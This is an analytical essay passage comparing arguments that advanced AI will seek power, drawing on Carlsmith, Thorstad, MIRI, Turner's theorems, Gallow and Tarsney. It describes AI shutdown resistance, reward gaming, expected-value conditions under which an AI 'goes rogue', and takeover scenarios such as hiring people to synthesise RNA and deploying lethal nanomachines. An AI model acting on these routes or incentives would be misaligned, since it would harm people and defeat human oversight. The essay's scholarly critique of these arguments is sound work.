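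"Generally" is much stronger than "some". MIRI needs the stronger word because it concludes that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence. If only one superintelligence in ten sought control, Carlsmith's premise 4 could easily be true, but MIRI's conclusion would be false for most of the systems people might build.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors, so anyone who reaches that figure by multiplying the probabilities of the premises has to give every premise more than 90%, including the power-seeking one.

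### The answers side by side

| Version | Role of instrumental convergence | Reading | How many agents | How much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bales and colleagues | Reason to expect power-seeking | Usefulness, with pursuit inferred from it | Some AI systems | Not specified in the thesis; a later step considers large amounts |
| Ngo and Bales, as quoted by Thorstad | Reason to expect power-seeking | Usefulness | Not specified; the thesis covers almost any goal | Not specified |
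| Hadshar | Reason for the premise, which includes the motive | Pursuit | Some capable, misaligned systems | Any amount |
| Carlsmith, shorter version | Reason for a premise | Pursuit | Some misaligned systems | Enough to be "high-impact" |
| Dung | Reason for premise 4 | Usefulness in the thesis; catastrophic pursuit in the premise | At least one system | Enough to disempower humanity permanently |
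| MIRI | Part of the power-seeking step | Catastrophic pursuit | Most superintelligences with goals unrelated to humans | As much as possible |

Authors who define the instrumental convergence thesis as a claim about usefulness all need the further claim that some AI systems will act accordingly. Only MIRI's step comes close to the full catastrophic pursuit claim, and it covers only superintelligences with the wrong goals.

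Seeking a great deal of power is also different from disempowering humanity. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that much of the discussion tries to show that AI systems might seize vast power, which doesn't establish that humans would lose theirs. For instance, a system might control most of the solar system's resources while people still governed themselves on Earth. Dung's premise 4 excludes this case because it is about attempts to disempower humanity. Hadshar's and Carlsmith's versions need a later premise to address it.

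### How the word "misaligned" moves the burden

An argument might start from the usefulness claim and define misalignment broadly. Thorstad reports that Ngo and Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". Thorstad's example is a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Its goal is undesirable, so it counts as misaligned, and more money and influence would help it promote green tea. But it might also care about people's freedom and have no interest in taking over.

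This definition makes it easy to argue that some systems will be misaligned, because almost any flaw counts. It is harder to explain why a system with a minor flaw would seek power. The usefulness of power doesn't settle that, so the argument needs something else, such as evidence that the flaws will be severe or that the system will care about very little besides its faulty goal.

Carlsmith's 2021 report instead puts the difficulty in premise 3. Once companies deploy practically PS-misaligned systems, some power-seeking follows by definition, so premise 4 only has to establish that companies will deploy them and that the damage will be large enough. But evidence that developers often give systems slightly wrong goals is not enough to support premise 3, because the flaws have to be of a kind that leads to power-seeking.

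A made-up example shows that the two definitions can give the same total. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 futures in which companies deploy powerful AI agents. In 80 of them, at least one agent has a goal that people would not want it to have. In 20 of those 80, such an agent seeks power in a high-impact way. If "misaligned" means having an undesirable goal, the calculation is:

P(misaligned) × P(seeks power | misaligned) = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2

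If it means having a goal that will lead to high-impact power-seeking, the calculation is:

P(misaligned) × P(seeks power | misaligned) = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The forecaster mistakenly multiplies the 0.8 from the broad definition by the 1 from the narrow one. Each number is correct under its own definition, but the result, 0.8, is four times too high.

This mistake is easy to make with Dung's argument. Dung defines an aligned model as one whose goals match what its designers want, so any mismatch makes a system misaligned. This definition supports premise 3, since many companies may eventually build powerful AI and a single failure would be enough. But when defending premise 4, Dung has to explain why most people don't try to take over the world. The explanation is partly that they couldn't, and partly that some people wouldn't even if they could, because they value the wellbeing of others and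 are in that sense aligned with humanity.

That is a different sense of "aligned". The green tea system could fail to match its designers' wishes and still value human wellbeing enough to leave people in charge. It would then count towards premise 3 without supporting premise 4. Dung's reply is that only a small fraction of possible goals involve human wellbeing. Whether this helps depends on how developers' methods select from the possible goals, and Bales and colleagues identify the same gap in the usefulness claim.

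MIRI avoids the ambiguity by specifying goals unrelated to humans. It therefore has to argue that developers won't manage to give a superintelligence any lasting concern for people. Its main comparison is with evolution, which selected human ancestors for reproductive success but gave them many desires, such as a taste for sugar and fat, that track reproductive success only loosely. MIRI expects training to produce similarly unpredictable goals. If training instead produced a mixture of strange goals and moderate concern for people, MIRI's power-seeking step wouldn't apply to the resulting system.

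MIRI also includes much of the pursuit claim in an earlier step, that a superintelligence will very probably behave in a goal-oriented way. Gowers recalls arguing to Yudkowsky in January 2025 that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. MIRI's definition of goal-oriented behavior requires only that the AI keep changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, not that it have wants or feelings.

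MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks its plans but never holds back out of fairness or mercy. A superintelligence that pursued its goals this way would have little reason to stop at a moderate amount of power. But a system can be persistent without being that single-minded. People finish long projects while caring about many other things, so MIRI needs evidence that very capable AI systems will be more like Stockfish than like people in this respect.

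### What evidence would count

Some of these differences are only verbal. The probability of catastrophe is the same whether an author lists instrumental convergence as a premise or offers it in support of one, and whether the argument has four parts or six. How broadly an author defines "misaligned" is also a verbal matter, provided the author keeps to one definition throughout. Thorstad drops the conditional wording from Carlsmith's premises, which is harmless as long as nobody multiplies the probabilities of the unconditional versions.

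The choice between the usefulness claim and the pursuit claim changes what counts as evidence. An author can defend the usefulness claim by reasoning about goals, as Bales and colleagues do with the theorem-proving system. To defend the pursuit claim, an author needs to know something about what the agents that developers build will value, how they will plan and what their training will discourage. In Hadshar's interviews with six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, one roughly guessed that conceptual arguments deserved 60% of the weight and empirical examples 40%.

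It also matters which kinds of power-seeking an author means. Bales and colleagues note that AI systems might pursue some of the subgoals and not others. The legal scholar Peter Salib, for example, argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling the goals of its improved successor. If a model resisted shutdown in an experiment, that would be some evidence about self-preservation, but much less about whether AI systems will try to improve themselves or accumulate resources.

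How many systems a premise covers affects how much a single case can prove. One clear instance of a deployed system seeking power to achieve a misaligned goal would establish Hadshar's power-seeking step, if the system was capable enough to count, but it would do little to support MIRI's claim about what superintelligences generally want. A superintelligence that had strange goals but left people alone would be a serious problem for MIRI's claim, but it would be consistent with Hadshar's and Carlsmith's premises, which are only about "some" systems.

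How much power an AI system would seek is harder to test, because no experiment can safely offer it a real chance to take over. If a model takes extra computing time in an experiment, that doesn't show it would take over if it could. MIRI thinks good behaviour in tests is equally uninformative about how a superintelligence would act. It compares such testing to judging whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

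On MIRI's view, tests that found no power-seeking would be almost no evidence against its version of the premise, though they would count against a premise like Hadshar's if the tested systems were capable and goal-directed enough. MIRI's claim that long-term planning brings relentless persistence is easier to check. As support, MIRI cites OpenAI's o1 model, which planned further ahead than earlier language models and also acted more tenaciously. If agents completed very long projects but readily stopped when asked, that would be evidence against the claim, although MIRI could reply that a superintelligence would behave the same way until it had a real opportunity to take control.

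## The view that the argument needs a strong thesis nobody has established

Thorstad accepts much of the argument that AI could bring catastrophe, including that power would help with a wide range of goals and that it would be no surprise if AI systems had somewhat wrong goals. But the last two premises of Carlsmith's argument concern the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad argues that these premises need the catastrophic pursuit claim, which says that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would pursue power even if humans lost all control. Showing that AI systems would find power useful, or even pursue some of it, is not enough. Thorstad finds that neither the usual informal reasoning nor the best-known mathematical results establish the catastrophic pursuit claim.

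### How badly misaligned a system would have to be

The first step in the informal reasoning is that companies will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents. The second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue things such as power to a degree that would disempower humanity if they succeeded. The steps connect only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both. The green tea system, whose only fault is caring slightly too much about tea, counts as misaligned on the common definitions. Definitions this broad make the first step easy to believe, but the second is hard to believe about such a system.

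Thorstad describes two stronger kinds of misalignment that could support the second step:

- Catastrophic underweighting: the agent treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should.
- Rapid swamping: the agent values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

Suppose the tea system scores human disempowerment at minus one billion and each extra cup of tea at plus one. If ruling the world would let it get people to drink a trillion more cups, the gain would outweigh the loss by a factor of a thousand. If the value it assigns to tea levels off, so that no amount is worth more than a million, the gain could never outweigh the loss.

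These made-up numbers show a weakness in the contrast between slight and severe misalignment. A system might value each cup only slightly too much, behave sensibly in every test, and still prefer a takeover once enough tea was at stake. People would be safe if the value it placed on more tea levelled off, or if it refused to trade human freedom for anything. The green tea example doesn't settle whether training produces values like that, which is an empirical question.

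Writers who expect severe misalignment point to the two training problems that Carlsmith describes: rewards can be faulty, and the goals a system learns can generalise badly. One agent was rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

Thorstad agrees that such faults will occur and that some will go unnoticed, but replies that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that none is nearly as severe as the argument needs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that tries to cure cancer as quickly as possible by inducing tumours in every living person and running trials on them. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rejected it because the aim of a cure is to save lives and end suffering. A system that has learned from text on nearly every area of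 human knowledge can tell that it shouldn't pursue such a goal at all costs.

The conversation with GPT-4o is a good answer to Russell's story, which depends on a machine that takes its instructions literally, but it is much weaker evidence about a system's goals. In the 2024 paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation and says that anyone who expects superintelligent agents to lack moral motivation must argue for that claim. The conversation bears mainly on understanding. Thorstad also concedes that a system that aimed to disempower people would have no reason to tell them, so a system with terrible goals could have given the same reply.

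### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power. Most of their theorems build on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad explains in detail.

Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves among a finite set of states, one of which might be "switched off". A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. A discount rate, γ, determines how much later rewards count. If γ is close to 0, rewards beyond the immediate future count for almost nothing, and if it is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. An optimal agent chooses the course of action with the highest total discounted reward.

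The theorem applies to any reward function. Turner and colleagues shuffle the function's values among the states in every possible way and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each act.

In a simple hypothetical case, an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room with two positions, A and B, and stay in whichever it prefers. The three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign the rewards. In two of them, "off" gets the 3 and the agent switches itself off. In the other four, it enters the room. With nine positions and ten different rewards, the agent would switch itself off in only a tenth of the cases.

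The general result works the same way. Suppose two acts lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach by any other act, and the first region contains a copy of the second, meaning that after some relabelling of states, every pattern of visits available in the second is also available in the first. Then, at any discount rate, at least as many shufflings favour the first act as favour the second. In the theorem, "most" means only this. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so it offers very few options and most shufflings favour avoiding it.

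Turner and colleagues also prove that the region with more options gives the agent more power, which they define for a state *s* as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense measures how well the agent could expect to do from *s* before its reward function is known. From these results Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

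### From keeping options open to taking control

An agent could avoid shutdown without trying to disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting, because the theorem supports a claim about shutdown while the argument for catastrophe needs one about disempowerment. Resistance to shutdown is relevant to whether people could simply turn off a system that was trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why the system would try. The conjecture about resources might explain it, but only if agents wanted enough resources to leave humans powerless, and the theorem doesn't establish how much they would want. Turner and colleagues' definition of power doesn't help either, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in that sense too.

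An older model comes closer to the conclusion the argument needs. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares described a superintelligence that moves resources among the regions of a universe. It will strip the resources from a region it doesn't care about if it can use them better elsewhere, which would be a catastrophe for anyone living there. But Thorstad objects that results like this depend on a claim about how the agent trades one value against another, not on instrumental convergence. Most of the danger in this model already comes from the agent's indifference to the region.

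Thorstad also asks whether the threat is durable, meaning that developers couldn't easily remove it. In a thought experiment, they replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Everything the agent does there is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the other regions offer, and by the theorem most shufflings favour going there.

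Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but then developers could deal with dangerous agents by teaching them about Dreamland. Alternatively, they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, however many states Dreamland has. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to that reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If the number of states makes no difference in Dreamland, little follows from shutdown being a single state.

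Dreamland is strongest as an objection to the method of counting favourable reward functions. The count depends on how finely a modeller happens to divide the world into states, and an agent needn't care about those divisions. Dreamland is not much of a practical remedy, because it would have to offer as much variety as everything the agent could do in the outside world.

Thorstad argues that even if everyone agreed on the states, the count would reveal little about any actual agent, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad calls this motivational inertness. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, Thorstad would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become a robber. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, three quarters of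 the 24 possible shufflings favour a crime, but having more crimes to choose from doesn't make anyone more likely to commit one.

The count would predict behaviour only if training picked values from the shuffled versions more or less at random, and Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training. Real developers select for behaviour they like, which should make dangerous values rarer than the count implies, although developers can select only on behaviour they observe.

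### What follows about a randomly chosen agent

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has desires that assign a number to every way the world could turn out, and it always chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow asks whether people who knew nothing else about Sia's desires could predict its choices better than by guessing. If Sia had *n* acts to choose from, they would need a reason to give one of them a probability above 1/*n*.

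Gallow finds three biases of this kind. Sia leans towards choices that leave less up to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. Preserving desires is on Bostrom's list of convergent values, but Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

Part of the explanation is that pursuing these things can interfere with an agent's goal. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would only delay the delivery.

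Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with such small downsides that it would be willing to accept them. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling Sia's downsides small already assumes something about its desires. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims to know nothing about those desires, but it has less force against someone who expects companies to build systems with particular kinds of goals, such as making as much money as possible over many years, because that person can say something about what such a system would give up.

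A preference for having more choices later isn't necessarily a preference for power. The two can coincide, as Gallow allows, since an agent with more resources can often do more things. But disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer other agents to interact with, a possibility that Thorstad credits to Gallow. Tarsney also points out that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power.

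Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that a machine superintelligence would probably lead to existential catastrophe. This result limits how much anyone can infer from not knowing an AI's goals. It doesn't settle how dangerous real systems are, because training doesn't produce desires at random and could as easily encourage power-seeking as suppress it.

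### Whether the concept predicts anything

Arepo (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Arepo argues that writers have used the concept so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction about the real world, and that the definition may be impossible to repair. Arepo, who doesn't claim to be an expert, also compares the thesis with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, few of which came true.

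At least one attempt at a definition is fairly explicit. *Instrumental Convergence*, an article on the reference site Arbital with the same title as the page in Soares and Yudkowsky's book supplement, starts from all the computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could work as utility functions. A kind of behaviour is convergent if, intuitively, the best plan an agent could find would include it for at least 90% of those functions. People can disagree about whether a given behaviour meets this standard, but they would know what they were disagreeing about. However, this definition also counts possible goals, and developers don't choose an AI's goals by drawing short programs at random, so it is open to the objection that Thorstad raises against Turner and colleagues.

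One commenter on the post compared the thesis to predicting that an AI will need to be able to add in order to solve equations. The comparison fits the usefulness claim better than the pursuit claim, because an AI can't solve many equations without adding, but Sia can fetch the milk without taking over anything. Another commenter observed that humans show instrumentally convergent behaviour all the time. Arepo replied that humans are also disinclined to turn the world into paperclips, and that it would be inconsistent to treat human behaviour as evidence about machines only when it fits the thesis.

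A more substantial defence describes what training might do, rather than what most possible goals would imply. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, so it tends to produce models that get high scores. An AI that secretly copied itself to a computer outside its developers' control would have a powerful helper that could raise its score on almost any task. Arepo responded that this holds only to the extent that the reward in training represents the complexity of the real world, which no training environment can fully do. Researchers can at least investigate this disagreement by studying how trained models behave in new surroundings.

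Carlsmith's version of the thesis is also less open to the charge of vagueness, because it specifies the conditions under which a system would be expected to seek power. A system that met all of them and regularly did not seek power would be evidence against the thesis.

### "A wide range" of agents and "some" systems

Logically, Carlsmith doesn't need the claim that Thorstad attributes to the argument. That claim is about a wide range of agents, while premise 4 is about "some" systems, and a single successful takeover could make premise 5 true.

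Much of the criticism still holds after this correction. Someone who expects only one system to attempt a takeover still has to give a reason for expecting that one to, and neither the usefulness of power nor a count of shuffled rewards provides it. If every deployed system resembles the milder version of the tea system, none will attempt a takeover, and even the claim that some will is false.

But the reason can be more modest than the one Thorstad asks for. It has to show that severe faults will occasionally go uncaught in the systems companies build, not that they are typical of intelligent agents. Faulty rewards and goals that generalise badly better support this weaker claim, since developers differ in skill and caution and one bad failure might be enough. The faults needn't involve instrumental convergence. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, suggests that training can make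 models tend to seek power whether or not it is useful for their goals.

The possibility that many systems each take a little power is harder for Thorstad to answer. Catastrophic underweighting and rapid swamping both describe how an agent would weigh human disempowerment against something else it wants. If no system's own actions would disempower humanity, no system has to make that tradeoff. People who fish the same lake may all want the fish to survive but still empty it, because each takes a few extra fish that make no difference on their own. AI systems that run companies could likewise value human control and still erode it.

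The pursuit claim is sufficient for that route if it holds for enough of the systems that matter. Thorstad does not dispute that agents often pursue modest amounts of power. A critic of this route would need different objections, perhaps that systems that valued human control would notice the danger and agree to stop, or that too few systems would share the fault.

Carlsmith's probability for each premise is conditional on the earlier premises, a condition Thorstad drops. Anyone estimating how much the criticism lowers Carlsmith's total has to restore it. Suppose someone doubts that flawed systems will seek power at all, and so halves Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3. The total falls from about 5.1% to about 2.6%. Without the conditions, they might also halve the figure for premise 4 for the same reason and get about 1.3%, which counts one doubt twice.

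A claim can also be fairly probable even though nobody has established it. Thorstad thinks the attention governments now give to existential risk from AI, such as the international summit Britain convened in 2023, requires a correspondingly strong argument. Carlsmith uses a different standard. He gives premise 3 a probability of only 40% and still finds the overall probability worrying. To bring that probability close to zero, a critic would need positive evidence that training reliably prevents severe misalignment. The moral understanding that language models show is some evidence of this, but only if they also act on it when they could gain by doing otherwise.

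## The view that a weak thesis is enough when takeover is easy

Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, but Carlsmith thinks a similar guarantee could matter a great deal to an AI deciding whether to take over the world. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, an essay from February 2025, he argues that the usefulness of power is rarely enough to determine whether an AI will try to take it. The attempt might fail or involve things the AI objects to, or the AI might do better by behaving well. But if one system could take over very easily and by many routes, it could mostly ignore the risk of failure and avoid the steps it objects to, so a slight preference for ruling the world might be enough to make it try.

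The essay is partly a criticism of Carlsmith's own 2021 report, which he thinks left instrumental convergence too "amorphous". He now says that we have to look at all of an AI's motivations and options together, rather than just point to some part of its motivations that gives it some incentive to seek power. Much of this framework comes from his earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024).

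### What has to be true of the AI

Carlsmith says that an AI goes rogue if it tries to gain or keep power in problematic ways that nobody intended. He lists three sets of conditions for the standard case, in which power is a means to something else:

- Agency: the AI can make plans, its plans drive what it does, it sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and the plans it considers include going rogue.
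- Motivation: it cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period to gain the power and then use it.
- Incentives: going rogue is its best choice overall, given everything it wants and everything it could do.

The time condition rules out many ordinary tasks. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code might benefit from a lot of extra computing power, but it wouldn't have time to steal it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs that plan over unlimited periods, but people will want AIs that can help a company grow for five years or manage a retirement portfolio. He expects the agents that companies build to meet or nearly meet the agency and motivation conditions by default, because good assistants and employees need most of the same traits.

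An AI might also never consider going rogue. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this, as he was in the 2021 report, if the AI would like the idea once it thought of it. People would then be safe only as long as a superintelligence kept overlooking the option.

He is much less sure that the incentives will favour going rogue, even for superintelligent agents.

### Comparing the rogue option with the alternative

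Carlsmith analyses the incentives by comparing the AI's best rogue option with its best non-rogue option. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she gets about $10 million but has to live abroad under a false name. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. She would have to lie and steal, which she may dislike, and she might go to prison. Her alternative is to keep her job, which is a better option the more she likes the work and the salary.

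Carlsmith doesn't give a formula, but a simple one captures the comparison. The AI goes rogue if

pS + (1 − p)F − c > N

where

- p is its own estimate of its chance of success
- S is how much it values the situation after a success
- F is how much it values the situation after a failure
- c is the cost, by its own standards, of what it has to do along the way
- N is how much it values the best non-rogue option.

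If success is better than failure, the AI will make the attempt only if

p > (N + c − F) / (S − F)

The table applies this to four made-up cases, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Case | S | N | F | c | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contented AI | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | More than about 95% |
| The same AI with a mild dislike of the necessary steps | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.06 | No chance is high enough |
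| A discontented AI | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | More than 50% |
| A contented AI that loses little by failing | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | More than 50% |

The contented AI would find power useful, since success would raise its score from 0.90 to 0.95. But it would be risking 0.90 to gain 0.05, so it would make the attempt only if the odds of success were better than 18 to 1. If the necessary steps would lower its score by 0.06, it won't make the attempt even if success is certain. All four AIs satisfy the usefulness claim, but they behave very differently.

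The formula models the AI as a careful calculator of expected value, though Carlsmith doesn't assume real systems will be quite like that. It still shows why he wants to combine several methods of keeping AIs safe. Strengthening an AI's objections to lying and hacking raises c, improving security lowers p, and making good behaviour more rewarding raises N. Carlsmith is wary of making failure worse for the AI, for both ethical and practical reasons, although the last row of the table shows why it might be tempting.

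How much room these methods have depends on N. One commenter on the 2024 post expects a misaligned AI to see almost no value in the best peaceful option, because the AI's values would barely overlap with ours. If N is 0.05, success is worth 1, failure is worth nothing, and the steps have no downside of their own, then a chance of success just over 5% is enough.

### What easy takeover removes from the comparison

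Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The argument that Carlsmith reconstructs from Bostrom and Yudkowsky makes the slightly stronger assumption that one AI could take over extremely easily and by an extremely wide variety of paths.

If takeover is easy, p is close to 1, and the possibility of failure hardly affects the AI's choice. If there are also many paths to takeover, the AI can probably find one it doesn't object to, so c is close to 0. The AI then goes rogue if S is even slightly greater than N. This is why Carlsmith says the argument needs only very weak forms of instrumental convergence in this case.

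Bostrom's paperclip examples show how small an AI's gain from takeover can be. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make one paperclip. It is 99.9% sure that it has done so, and taking over the world to keep checking would make it 99.99% sure. If takeover were certain to succeed and had no downside, the AI would take over. But if trying carried a 1% chance that people would shut it down and destroy the paperclip, its chance of having a paperclip would fall to about 99%, and it would do better not to try.

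The claim that an AI would have many paths to takeover is more doubtful. Its defenders imagine that developers give an AI a firm rule against lying or killing, but the AI finds a plan that its internal definition of "lying" or "killing" doesn't cover. Carlsmith replies that developers with good control over an AI's objections could give it many, including one to taking over at all, and it might then have few paths left.

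An AI might also object to the result of a takeover, not just the steps. Thorstad refuses to rob the bank partly out of concern for other people's welfare. If an AI cares in a similar way about humans governing themselves, it will see every successful takeover as bad, however gentle. In the formula, this lowers S, and neither a high chance of success nor a wide choice of paths can make up for it.

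In a 2024 post, Carlsmith similarly notes that a person might like to inherit a flourishing kingdom but not want to rule the radioactive wasteland left after conquering it. He also gives the example of someone who wants to make a paperclip and to spend the week with their family, and who might not leave home for a month to make extra sure of the paperclip. One can always reply that the AI will be powerful enough to take over without giving up anything else it wants, but this assumes even more about its abilities.

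So Carlsmith's weak thesis is still stronger than the claim that power is useful. Power has to be useful enough to make takeover better than the best alternative, given everything else the AI values. This follows almost automatically if the AI cares only about paperclips, but it may not follow if the AI also has a moderate concern for people.

Another commenter on the 2024 post argued that an AI could get much of what it wanted lawfully, by selling its labour and buying as many paperclips as it liked. The abilities that make takeover easy would also make the AI rich, so N might rise along with p. MIRI rejects the idea that trade will protect people, arguing that trade breaks down when one side has more to gain by overpowering the other. It points out that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. The comparison is fair for an AI that has no concern for humans, but MIRI also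 notes that the horses' survival then depended on how much people cared about them.

### A model in which takeover always works

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyzes a case in which an AI that "confronts" humans is certain to succeed. At each step, the AI receives a fixed reward, and humans have a constant chance of permanently switching it off. Confronting them brings a one-time penalty but ends the threat of shutdown for good.

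Suppose the AI receives a reward of 1 per step, the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, and the AI values each step's reward 1% less than the one before. Cooperating forever is worth about 50. Confronting humans immediately is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses by doing so. The AI will confront them unless that loss is more than about 49.

Saklakov rightly describes this as a strong incentive to remove the threat of shutdown, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If half of all takeover attempts failed and ended in shutdown, confronting humans would be worth at most 49.5 and the AI would do slightly better by cooperating. An impatient AI, which valued each step's reward at least 10% less than the one before, would cooperate even if takeover carried no other penalty, because it would lose one step's reward while taking over.

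This AI gains nothing from a takeover except safety from shutdown. If humans were certain never to switch it off, it would have no reason to confront them. The model therefore doesn't show whether an AI would take over to get more resources. It also defines an aligned AI as one that incurs an enormous penalty for confrontation, so the result for aligned systems largely follows from the definition.

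### Why near-absolute power is a special case

The formal part of Tarsney's 2025 paper gives a more general reason to treat easy takeover separately. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree whose branches depend on either the agent's choices or chance. Each strategy produces a probability distribution over final outcomes, and Tarsney measures the agent's power by the range of distributions it could bring about. An agent with money and allies has many distributions available, compared with one for an agent that can only do nothing.

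Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by choosing them at random, without favouring any outcome over another. The agent then picks the option with the highest expected utility. If one option offers every possibility that a second does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra possibilities extend the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose that option, and would even run a small risk to get it.

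Most real choices involve a trade-off, however, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Imagine that there are ten possible outcomes and the agent has two options:

- Veto: it can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
- Boost: it can give any one outcome a 25% chance, and the other nine then have a chance of about 8% each.

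An agent that is happy with every outcome but one will choose the veto, because it can rule out the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the boost, because it gives that outcome a 25% chance, compared with 11% under the veto. Which option offers more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, therefore depends on the agent's goals.

This problem disappears when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about AIs with a good chance of getting near-absolute power than about AIs in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it and seeking power is often risky.

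Tarsney qualifies the conclusion in ways that match the formula. Near-absolute power may not tempt an agent whose other prospects are already very good (a high N), or one that would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney hasn't calculated how often random agents would seek power if they had a limited chance of success and a lot to lose, and says this would be the most interesting thing to find out. The paper also doesn't argue that the goals of real AIs will be close to random.

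Control of the world may also fall short of absolute power in Tarsney's sense. For example, an AI might want humans to govern themselves without interruption. It can't bring about that outcome by taking over, even if it later hands back control, so the theorem doesn't show that it has a reason to take over.

### The case for expecting a decisive advantage

MIRI argues that a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage very quickly. It imagines, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, or about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to win a conflict for the same reason a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

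Experiments would slow AIs down because faster thinking doesn't make physical tests run equally faster, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. MIRI replies that good planning and simulation reduce the need for tests, as they do for designers of space probes. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which it could test and build much faster than larger equipment.

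MIRI adds that a superintelligence could attempt many takeover plans at once and would need only one to work. If it had 20 independent plans, each with a 10% chance of working, at least one would work about 88% of the time. But real plans are unlikely to be independent, because people who discovered one might shut down the system behind all of them, and the same defence might stop several.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that an AI would mainly need high-quality thinking to gain a decisive advantage. An AI with an internet connection could earn money anonymously and hire people to do physical work, such as making RNA to order. If it understood proteins well enough, it might design tiny machines that spread unnoticed and then killed everyone at once. Soares also expects abilities to arrive in jumps. He thinks he could do much more with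 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers than with a million hours by six-year-olds.

Carlsmith finds the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing but questions whether technology generally works this way. The first aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years of further improvement. He also notes that the takeover stories depend heavily on nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking. Without these, he finds it harder to explain how an AI would win through persuasion, economic success or the seizure of ordinary weapons. Soares thinks those technologies are available and would easily be enough.

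### Rivals, defences and slower progress

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if AI abilities rose extremely fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AIs will already exist in large numbers. The agent's developers may have used them to strengthen their computer security, search for weaknesses in their monitoring and watch the new system. Other companies' AIs will also be improving.

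In a very simple model where AI progress keeps accelerating, even a small lead eventually becomes enormous. Carlsmith doubts this would hold once real-world obstacles are included. He is also unsure how much of an advantage one superintelligence would have over a great many fast AIs that were only somewhat better than humans.

Slower progress would give defenders more time to study each generation of AIs and use that generation to prepare for the next. It would also help rivals stay close behind, which might be good or bad for people, depending on what the rivals want.

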